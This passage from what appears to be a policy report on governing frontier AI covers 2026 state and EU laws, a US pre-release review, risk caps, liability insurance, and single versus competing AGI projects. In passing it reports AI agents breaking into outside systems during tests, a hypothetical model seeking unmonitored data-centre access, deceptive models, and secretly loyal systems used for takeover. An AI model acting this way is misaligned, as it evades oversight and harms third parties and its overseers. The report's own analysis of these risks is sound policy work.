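| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; protect whistleblowers; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | No |
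| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act (new powers since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Report serious incidents; submit to evaluation by the Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only by keeping a model off the European market |
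| US review before release (since August 2026) | Closed frontier models that pose national-security risks | Nothing, formally; companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release | None, formally | It can delay a release by up to 30 days |

SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own safety framework, so breaking promises that used to be voluntary now carries a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and may rewrite it, so the penalty also gives it a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is tiny for a large developer: $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

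How a law defines a frontier model may matter more than the fine it imposes. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Illinois's law closely tracks its thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. On a literal reading, these laws leave out some of the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules tied to a model's characteristics could quickly go out of date. It proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, an approach American governments already use in finance and insurance.

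SB 53 can reasonably be defended as a first step. Governments risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the law eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. They accept that California will have to strengthen how it assesses models and respond to recursive self-improvement.

Illinois goes furthest of the three states because it requires a check by someone other than the developer. Latham & Watkins describe this check as a compliance audit, though, so a company with an undemanding framework could presumably pass. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a duty to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. This duty may be more useful than the audit,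 because most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Only the European fine would hurt a leading developer. At 3% of a year's revenue, it would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current revenue rate. But the Commission has to find out what happened before it can fine anyone. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on an unclear definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

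Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December over their agents' break-ins. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests that led to those break-ins, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Act has a large gap, because developers run their most dangerous experiments before release.

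### The American review before release

In June President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. They briefed the major companies on it in August but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieces together its contents. The system covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk", though a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either term. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that may be classified.

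Companies have reason to doubt that the review is optional. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although Trump's order says it creates no licensing requirement.

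The review delays a release by a month at most and lets development continue. It could still slow development, because a company's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to a model while officials examined it. The company couldn't freely use the model to build its successor for up to 30 days, about twice the 14-day wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington.

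In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including groups as different as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the secret framework. They warned that showing it only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The government has good reason to hide its test questions, since developers could train models to pass them, but much less reason to hide which models the rules cover. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that outsiders who can't see the criteria can't tell whether a company won approval on merit or through political favour.

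### Amodei's five principles

Until this year Anthropic campaigned mainly for disclosure laws. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, under which the government could block the release of an unsafe model. His essay of 30 November extends the rules to training and internal use. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, set out its five principles for legislation:

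1. A developer assesses the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the model, and the government may block it if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
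5. Developers may not train or deploy increasingly capable models unless their safeguards improve to match.

States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied could still face lawsuits over any harm it caused, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

The fourth and fifth principles would limit speed. Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison makes sense because the wait stays the same length however fast the research becomes. If each generation of models has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be only about four generations a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait allows 26.

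The waiting period doesn't limit how much each turn achieves. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". But an authority could extend the waiting period, and Amodei's outline leaves the fifth principle's thresholds to legislators, who could make it much stricter by setting demanding ones.

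Anthropic's lobbying makes it hard to know how much of this the company would push for. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A repeat of the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met that test. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

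Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said some ideas, such as pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, doesn't think this excuses the draft. Cimino's explanation is fair for pacing, but Amodei had already called in June for a power to block models that posed "unacceptable risks", a much lower bar than imminent disaster.

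Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likes Amodei's essay but predicts that Anthropic will oppose any strong bill based on it. He suggests testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Such a bill may have a better chance once the new Democratic Congress meets in January, but Trump could veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes.

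### Hassabis's standards body

In July, shortly before he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, and independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board.

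The body would set benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

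Altman and Musk both spoke well of the idea of a FINRA for AI, and even David Sacks preferred it to direct regulation. But FINRA is not an encouraging model. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former enforcement chief who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy found at least 13 that deserved the label.

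The version now being planned is weaker than the one Hassabis proposed. A plan for federal oversight stalled inside the Trump administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without that oversight by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Like the voluntary White House Accord, the authority couldn't bind a company that refused to take part. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio foresaw this problem in July, when he said that Hassabis's plan needed a clear and precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory rules.

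### A cap on each company's risk

Amodei and Hassabis would both rely on thresholds for what a model can do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating the risk more directly, using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and bar companies from exceeding a cap of, for example, 1% a month.

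Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to use it for AI research and then sell it. Apart from the cap, the numbers here are invented. Three assessors, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, put the coming month's risk at 0.5%, 1.1% and 3%. The average is

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 1.1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.24%,

so the company can't go ahead. It could wait, but it could also change its plans. It might use another AI system to monitor the model, keep the model's reasoning in a form that people can read, and give a named person the power to shut it down. The assessors then lower their estimates to 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.9%. The average falls to 0.78%, and the company may use the model for a month.

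In the second week, the monitoring system catches the model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. The assessors raise their estimates to 1.5%, 2% and 4%, an average of 2.5%. The company then has to withdraw the model until it fixes the problem, whereas a rule that only slowed the company down would have let it keep the model running.

The outcome in this example also depends heavily on the choice of assessors. Without the third assessor, and with equal weights for the other two, the first average would have been 0.8% and the original plan would have passed. Companies would fight hard over those appointments. Nobody could check the estimates against results, because a company with a true risk of 1% a month would more likely than not go five years without a disaster. METR's existing report on frontier risks doesn't include numerical estimates.

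Even people at the AI Futures Project disagree about this kind of regulation. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued in response to Amodei's essay that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody knows how to reliably assess a future model's dangers. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

A cap of 1% a month is extremely loose. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and the cap allows nearly 14,000 times that risk per hour, for a far worse outcome. The AI Futures Project suggests it because it doubts that the United States could go much lower by itself and stay ahead of China. In the illustration that Gan borrowed for his model, the regime reduces the chance of takeover from 75% to around 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every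 month for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

However, a monthly cap doesn't limit total risk. If the companies took 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the cap to about 0.57% a month. A regime meant to buy time therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as a monthly one.

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with cruder rules. A government could make each company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, each company would have to publish the results of that 25%, so any capability research it disguised as safety work would benefit its rivals. In Gan's model, a slightly looser shared rule cut the risk of catastrophe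 by more than a third.

Fixed percentages also give officials less room for favouritism. Assessors under pressure from a hostile government could exaggerate the danger from one company, and nobody could prove they were biased. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic worry.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

A government could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, but an AI company could cause more damage than it can pay for, which would make it what lawyers call judgment-proof. A company worth $1 trillion that did $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a fifth of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the disaster.

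Compulsory insurance could help, as Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers, charge the risky ones more and refuse the riskiest. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. A fair premium would be $2 billion a year, and safeguards that halved the risk would save the developer $1 billion a year, a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine.

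Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect. He thinks it is most promising for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish a developer whose product fails them. He would therefore require cover only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' disasters and so have a reason to insist that they take care. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund his research.

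Insurance would slow developers only by making fast development more expensive, and some developers could afford the extra cost. It also fails for the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction, and a few companies together couldn't cover trillions of dollars in damage.

### Who would control the regulators?

Any of these rules could end up serving the companies they bind. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the conservative website Hot Air, alleges that Amodei wants to put AI development under institutions that Anthropic and its associates control. METR, Anthropic's main evaluator, has publicly said that the company redacted important findings, and an institution under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to say so. But there are few experts in the field, and they move between these organizations. Since working on *Trust but Verify*,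 one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Payment is a more concrete problem. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict.

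A regulator could avoid this by choosing the evaluator and billing the company. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework includes a version of this, a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers.

The burden on small developers looks manageable. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. But under a revenue threshold, a small company could release a dangerous open-weight model and face only light duties. Hassabis's threshold handles this better because it depends on what the model can do.

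Governments also lack people who can judge the evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government, lost its director in July after about three months in the job. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. Nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

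The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how a shortage of staff can make a seemingly strict rule ineffective. It examines a proposal under which the centre must evaluate every frontier model, but developers may release a model if the centre misses its deadline. Legislators could instead make developers wait for the evaluation, but a slow agency would then delay safe models too. With only about five frontier developers, a government wouldn't need a huge staff. The institute suggests that government assessors could be faster than a private industry built from scratch.

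### Would development move abroad?

American developers couldn't easily leave to escape the rules, because the US government controls exports of the advanced chips they would need. The greater worry is that foreign competitors would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and discoveries. Domestic rules could therefore hold American developers back for perhaps a year before they lost their lead.

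Slowing down might even lengthen the useful part of the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a government, so China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. A company that slowed down would have more time to improve its security before building such a system. Amodei also favours blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres.

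If American rules applied to everything sold in the United States, foreign developers would have to meet them to sell there. But as Kahn points out, a government that built a powerful model for its own military wouldn't need American customers, and its model could still endanger people everywhere.

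## Would a single project be safer than several competing companies?

Safety rules would limit the race between companies but not end it. A centralised project would end the race inside a country, or a group of countries, by putting one organisation in charge of all frontier development there. Some people want this in order to reach AGI before China, while others want a developer to be able to go slowly without a competitor overtaking it, and the two groups would build very different projects.

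### Three designs

The best-known proposal for a national project comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for, recommends first a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs.

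Supporters of an international project usually want to model it on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund and run, or on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built the first global communications satellite network. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, develops the Intelsat version in detail.

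In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to private companies but letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. His model works with one company or several, and the table shows the version with one.

| | National project | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The national government | Member states and investors, with 52% for the United States | Shareholders anywhere in the world |
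| Who directs it | The president and appointed officials | A board of member states | The company's board, under the host government's safety rules |
| Who gets the results | Whoever the government chooses | Members share the profits; other countries get a smaller share and limited access if they don't train frontier models | Customers buy them, shareholders profit and governments tax the profits |
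| What happens to existing companies | The government merges them, takes them over or hires them | They can work for the project under contract, but can't train frontier models independently | One company buys up the others, with the government's help |

The commission asked for less than the full nationalisation described in the first column. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their equipment top priority. The companies could keep competing. The recommendation doesn't mention safety, so the funding would mostly speed up the race between them.

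Calls for nationalisation have since come from the left too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and doesn't want oligarchs to control it. According to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Bernie Sanders proposed in June taking half of the AI companies' shares for the public, and Trump has also shown interest in public stakes. Public shareholding wouldn't by itself end the race, because the companies would still compete, with the government owning part of each. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked to be nationalised, but Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects they want the state involved so that it can take over their legal liabilities.

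Forethought's international plan has nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, led by the United States. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The eight founders other than the United States would share 15% of the equity. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including non-members that agree not to train frontier models. Other investors could buy 23%.

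With 52% of the vote, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the vote and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The allies would also have some physical protection. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would hold a kill switch and an encrypted part of the model.

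The voting rules could give the United States a two-thirds majority on its own. Companies may buy equity in the project but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and nobody else received the votes attached to it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The other founders' consent would then be the only legal check on the United States, and Forethought's draft treaty omits the requirement for that consent.

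The treaty also lets outsiders train models with up to 10^27 operations without permission. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. The project could lower the limit, but it would have to lower it a lot to come close to having a monopoly.

Bostrom relies more on property law than on treaties. If rich and powerful people in many countries own part of the company, they have a reason to defend it against a government that tries to seize it. Foreign rivals might feel less desperate to build their own AGI if they shared in the profits and had some voting rights. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, but could still ban unsafe products or stop development until the company met its standards.

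He also argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He estimates that a project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everybody owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. Share ownership around the world today scores about 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and owning shares doesn't necessarily bring much influence. One of Bostrom's illustrative share classes carries 1,000 votes per share and another carries one, so somebody who held 1% of the shares, all in the first class, would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held the second.

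Anthropic's listing in November moved the world closer to this model. Almost anyone can now buy its shares, but its co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote. The government's side of the bargain is missing, because the Pentagon has spent much of the year trying to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. Wide ownership could also make a pause harder, because shareholders who would resist a government seizure of their company would probably also resist a government order to stop its work for a year.

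### Would it make the race slower?

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It uses "Western" to mean roughly "American", and examines how merging the projects, or closing all but one, would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no domestic rivals to race. Forethought thinks this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might race each other and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Merging them would also end any race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer. On this view, a single project should be compared with several well-regulated ones.

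Two years later, the companies are not well regulated, because current American rules hardly limit how fast anyone develops AI. This makes the case for a single project stronger than it was in 2024, unless stricter rules arrive soon.

The largest potential gain from a single project is more time to pause. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic this autumn was about seven weeks, so it could have stopped for roughly that long before losing first place. The American lead over China averages about seven months. A single American project could therefore stop for about four times as long before a Chinese developer caught up, assuming China did not speed up in response.

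It could also combine the companies' computing power and extend that lead. Forethought points out that going faster early on can reduce racing later, because a country with a long lead can afford to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But several things could shrink the lead instead:

- China might merge its own projects, possibly faster and more efficiently than the United States did.
- A large government project might be bureaucratic and less inventive.
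- China might try harder to steal American models, or to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from.

Even if a single project had a longer lead over China, it might not use that lead to slow down. If politicians had presented the project to the public as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to announce a six-month pause when it was close to succeeding. Forethought is unsure whether a single project would increase or reduce racing with China overall, but its best guess is that racing would increase.

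That guess depends on what the project is for. The commission's recommendation calls for racing, and a Chinese official who read it would sensibly conclude that China should hurry. An American project that invited foreign inspectors and capped its own speed would give China less reason to hurry, but it would be much harder to get through Congress.

### Would it be harder to rob?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably infiltrated their companies already. He said they see their job as making theft difficult and annoying for China, since they can't prevent it. The measures that might work would slow a company down while its rivals carried on.

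A single project could accept the delays that strong security causes, because it wouldn't be racing other companies. It could also use the government's best security and spend more on protection than any one company can. Thieves would have only one target, whereas when three companies have nearly equal models, a thief can pick the one with the weakest defenses.

Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but argues that it would also be a more attractive target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and with more resources. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. And the government could get much of the security benefit without merging the companies, by providing or requiring strong security at several of them.

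Forethought argues that better security would help most against weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, who would no longer be able to get in. It would help less against China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest reason to steal the models. So a single project might keep dangerous models away from terrorists but still fail to protect the American lead.

An international project would be harder to protect than a national one. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that keeping the technology from spreading would be hard, "if not impossible", and that this alone might make the idea unworkable. Bostrom has the same worry about a CERN for AGI, whose staff would come from all over the world and might have diplomatic protection. Forethought's proposal partly addresses this, because five of the nine countries that would be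 founding members already share secret intelligence.

### How much power would it have?

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of today's companies and no Western competitor. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the government, because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not with six.

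In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of a country. People who attempt a coup today need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". The group could also train the systems to be secretly loyal to it. Competitors with similar expertise might discover this, but if there were only one project, few outsiders would be able to check.

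The law could limit what a single project does. Forethought suggests restricting it to pretraining models and testing their safety, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve some competition and give the public better access. But these limits would be hard to enforce. Companies in a competitive market must sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models because a rule required it, and the people in charge could change that rule once they had enough power. As of 2024, Forethought had not seen a plan that solved this problem.

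Separate companies don't spread power very widely either. Kokotajlo points out that if one to five companies each run millions of copies of a few top systems, about ten artificial minds could decide almost everything. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because their individual decisions could also harm millions of people.

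That comparison seems to count against a national project even more than against the companies. The president would presumably have the final say over the project too, so one person would control both the nuclear weapons and the most capable AI. Altman and Amodei can at least be sued and regulated, and either one's company can overtake the other's.

Competitors also expose each other's mistakes. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, which is how it found break-ins by its own models. In December Kaplan publicly explained why OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss would miss some of its most capable models. Inside a single project, he might have made the same objection in a meeting, and a manager might have overruled him. If the project were secret, METR might not be allowed to report on it.

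Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising AI development would be good. It guesses that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. It expects the difference between a good and a bad single project to matter more than the choice between one project and several.

The answer depends partly on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Forethought's researchers put the chance that it leads to doom below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field do. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a considerable risk of dictatorship in exchange for a moderate reduction in that chance. But to favor a single project, they would also have to reject Forethought's view that it wouldn't reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much.

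Views differ within Forethought. Its 2026 plan tentatively favors an international project as the best feasible option, because such a project could have the monopoly that makes pausing possible without giving one country all the power. The main doubts it raises are about bureaucracy, bad decisions and, again, concentrated power.

### One bad project, or one good one?

In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a reader argued that the paper had missed an important reason to have fewer projects. Each project might produce a misaligned system, so more projects make it more likely that at least one will. If destroying is easier than protecting, one misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent, even if nobody is racing.

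Suppose each project has a 10% chance, an invented figure, of producing a system that causes a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 10% with one project, 27% with three and 47% with six.

A Forethought author replied that one good project among several might save everybody. It could find and share a reliable way to align AI, prove that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or show that a careful company can also succeed commercially. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable method, and one discovery is enough for all. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

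The two calculations are nearly the same, and the answer depends on whether a good project can stop or correct the bad ones before they do serious damage. The author thought that good projects would have the advantage for the next few years, but that it could easily shift to the bad ones once AI could design weapons that might end the world.

Both calculations are only approximate, because real projects don't succeed or fail independently. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had break-ins during tests by the same outside company. If six projects use similar methods, the risk that at least one causes a disaster might be lower than if they were independent, but the chance that at least one finds a solution would be lower too.

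The reader doubted that companies would share valuable safety discoveries with competitors, and had seen no race to the top on safety. Companies were also releasing models that lied, and customers, including the reader, were using them anyway. This has changed somewhat since then. OpenAI shelved a model that was reportedly too deceptive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published sensitive figures about their training.

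Forethought's author also came to worry more about racing, and later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. Two can still check each other, and could agree on a pause more easily than six. In formal models of racing, having fewer developers is also mostly safer, but these models leave out the risk that the remaining developers abuse their power.

### What the historical projects show

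The Manhattan Project shows how fast a government can move. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, at a cost of about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. But there was no thriving industry to take over. Anthropic's market value alone briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. To nationalise the leading AI companies, the government would have to pay enormous compensation or fight a legal battle over whether it could avoid paying.

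The Manhattan Project's record on restraint is discouraging. The original reason to hurry was the fear of a German bomb, but the work continued after American investigators learned by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. Secrecy also weakened democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the project existed, as Bostrom notes, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. Yet the secrecy did not stop Soviet spies from passing on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union, the most important rival, tested a close copy in 1949.

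CERN is evidence that governments can share an expensive laboratory for decades. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, about three years after they began formal talks. But its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results, so its members had no reason to steal from it or to build a secret rival. A CERN for AGI would have to keep secrets from some of the world's best spies, and CERN's history offers no evidence that it could.

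Intelsat is a closer comparison, because satellites had both commercial and strategic value. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress committed the United States to a global satellite system in August 1962, and the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement two years later. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969. COMSAT, the private company that managed it, had raised $200 million by selling shares, about $2 billion in today's money.

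The agreement came quickly because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it needed support from some European members. In return for this early control, it promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but chose to share it, mainly to gain influence in the Cold War. This shows that a leading country will sometimes share control of an important technology. But the American government controlled the West's rockets, so no ally could have built a competing network at the time. The telephone company AT&T had only planned one, whereas AI companies are already selling their services to a billion people.

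Intelsat also never had a complete monopoly. The Soviet Union set up a small rival in 1971, and armed forces built their own classified satellites. A rival satellite network does little harm, but a secret military AI project that continued alongside the international one would defeat the main purpose of having a single project.

Two years would be fast for a treaty, but AI models would become far more capable between the start of the talks and the signing. Bostrom considers speed one of the main advantages of his own model, which needs no new institution. He also argues that if the great powers were ever willing to close their own projects and join a shared one, they might also accept a company in which they all owned shares.

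### What if the government is dismissive?

The safety of a single project would depend heavily on who ran it. The current American government takes some dangers seriously. It reviews some models for national-security risks before release, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two. But President Trump refused to back a slowdown, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude.

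When several companies compete, a careful one can refuse an order, hold back a model or publish a warning against the government's wishes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done some of this in 2026. A national project would turn their researchers into government employees or contractors. Those who objected could resign, but they couldn't start a more careful competitor.

Suppose that several companies carry a 16% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that a single project would carry 8% under a careful government, because it could pause, and 30% under a dismissive one. These numbers are invented too. If *p* is the chance that the government in charge at the critical moment is careful, the single project is safer when

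8*p* + 30(1 − *p*) < 16,

which means when *p* is above 64%. If the project also adds a 5% risk that somebody uses it to seize power, *p* has to be above 86%. Few people who follow American politics would put it that high.

The comparison depends as much on the 16% risk estimate for competing companies as on the 30% estimate for a project under the dismissive government. Somebody who put the risk from competition at 40% would choose the single project even under that government. On that view, careful companies achieve little because competition soon forces them to be less careful. A badly run project might also be slow, especially if the best researchers refused to work for it. That would leave more time for safety research, as long as China didn't use the time to overtake the project.

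A project that took several years might span an election, and a careful president couldn't guarantee a careful successor. A bad government could also do damage without a national project, by regulating the companies badly or forcing them to drop their safeguards. Forethought similarly argues that a well-run project and well-regulated companies both need a competent government. But if the government fails, separate companies would still have some ability to refuse its demands, which is a good reason to prefer them while nobody knows who will be in charge.

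An international project would make the outcome less dependent on one election. According to Forethought's plan, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a coalition is safer than any single member, and each country will insist on checks because it fears the others. That protection is limited because the US would hold 52% of the vote. A dismissive president could make most of the routine decisions without the allies, including, perhaps, how quickly to train the next model. The allies could still use their kill switches, but probably only once, and only on half of the data centres, because American soldiers could reach the others first.

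## Could governments agree to halt or limit AI development?

A single project run by the United States and its allies would leave China developing AI separately. To slow or stop the whole field, rival governments would have to accept the same limits and find a way to verify that everyone kept to them. The United States and China matter most, because nearly all the leading developers are in one or the other.

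### What a halt would require

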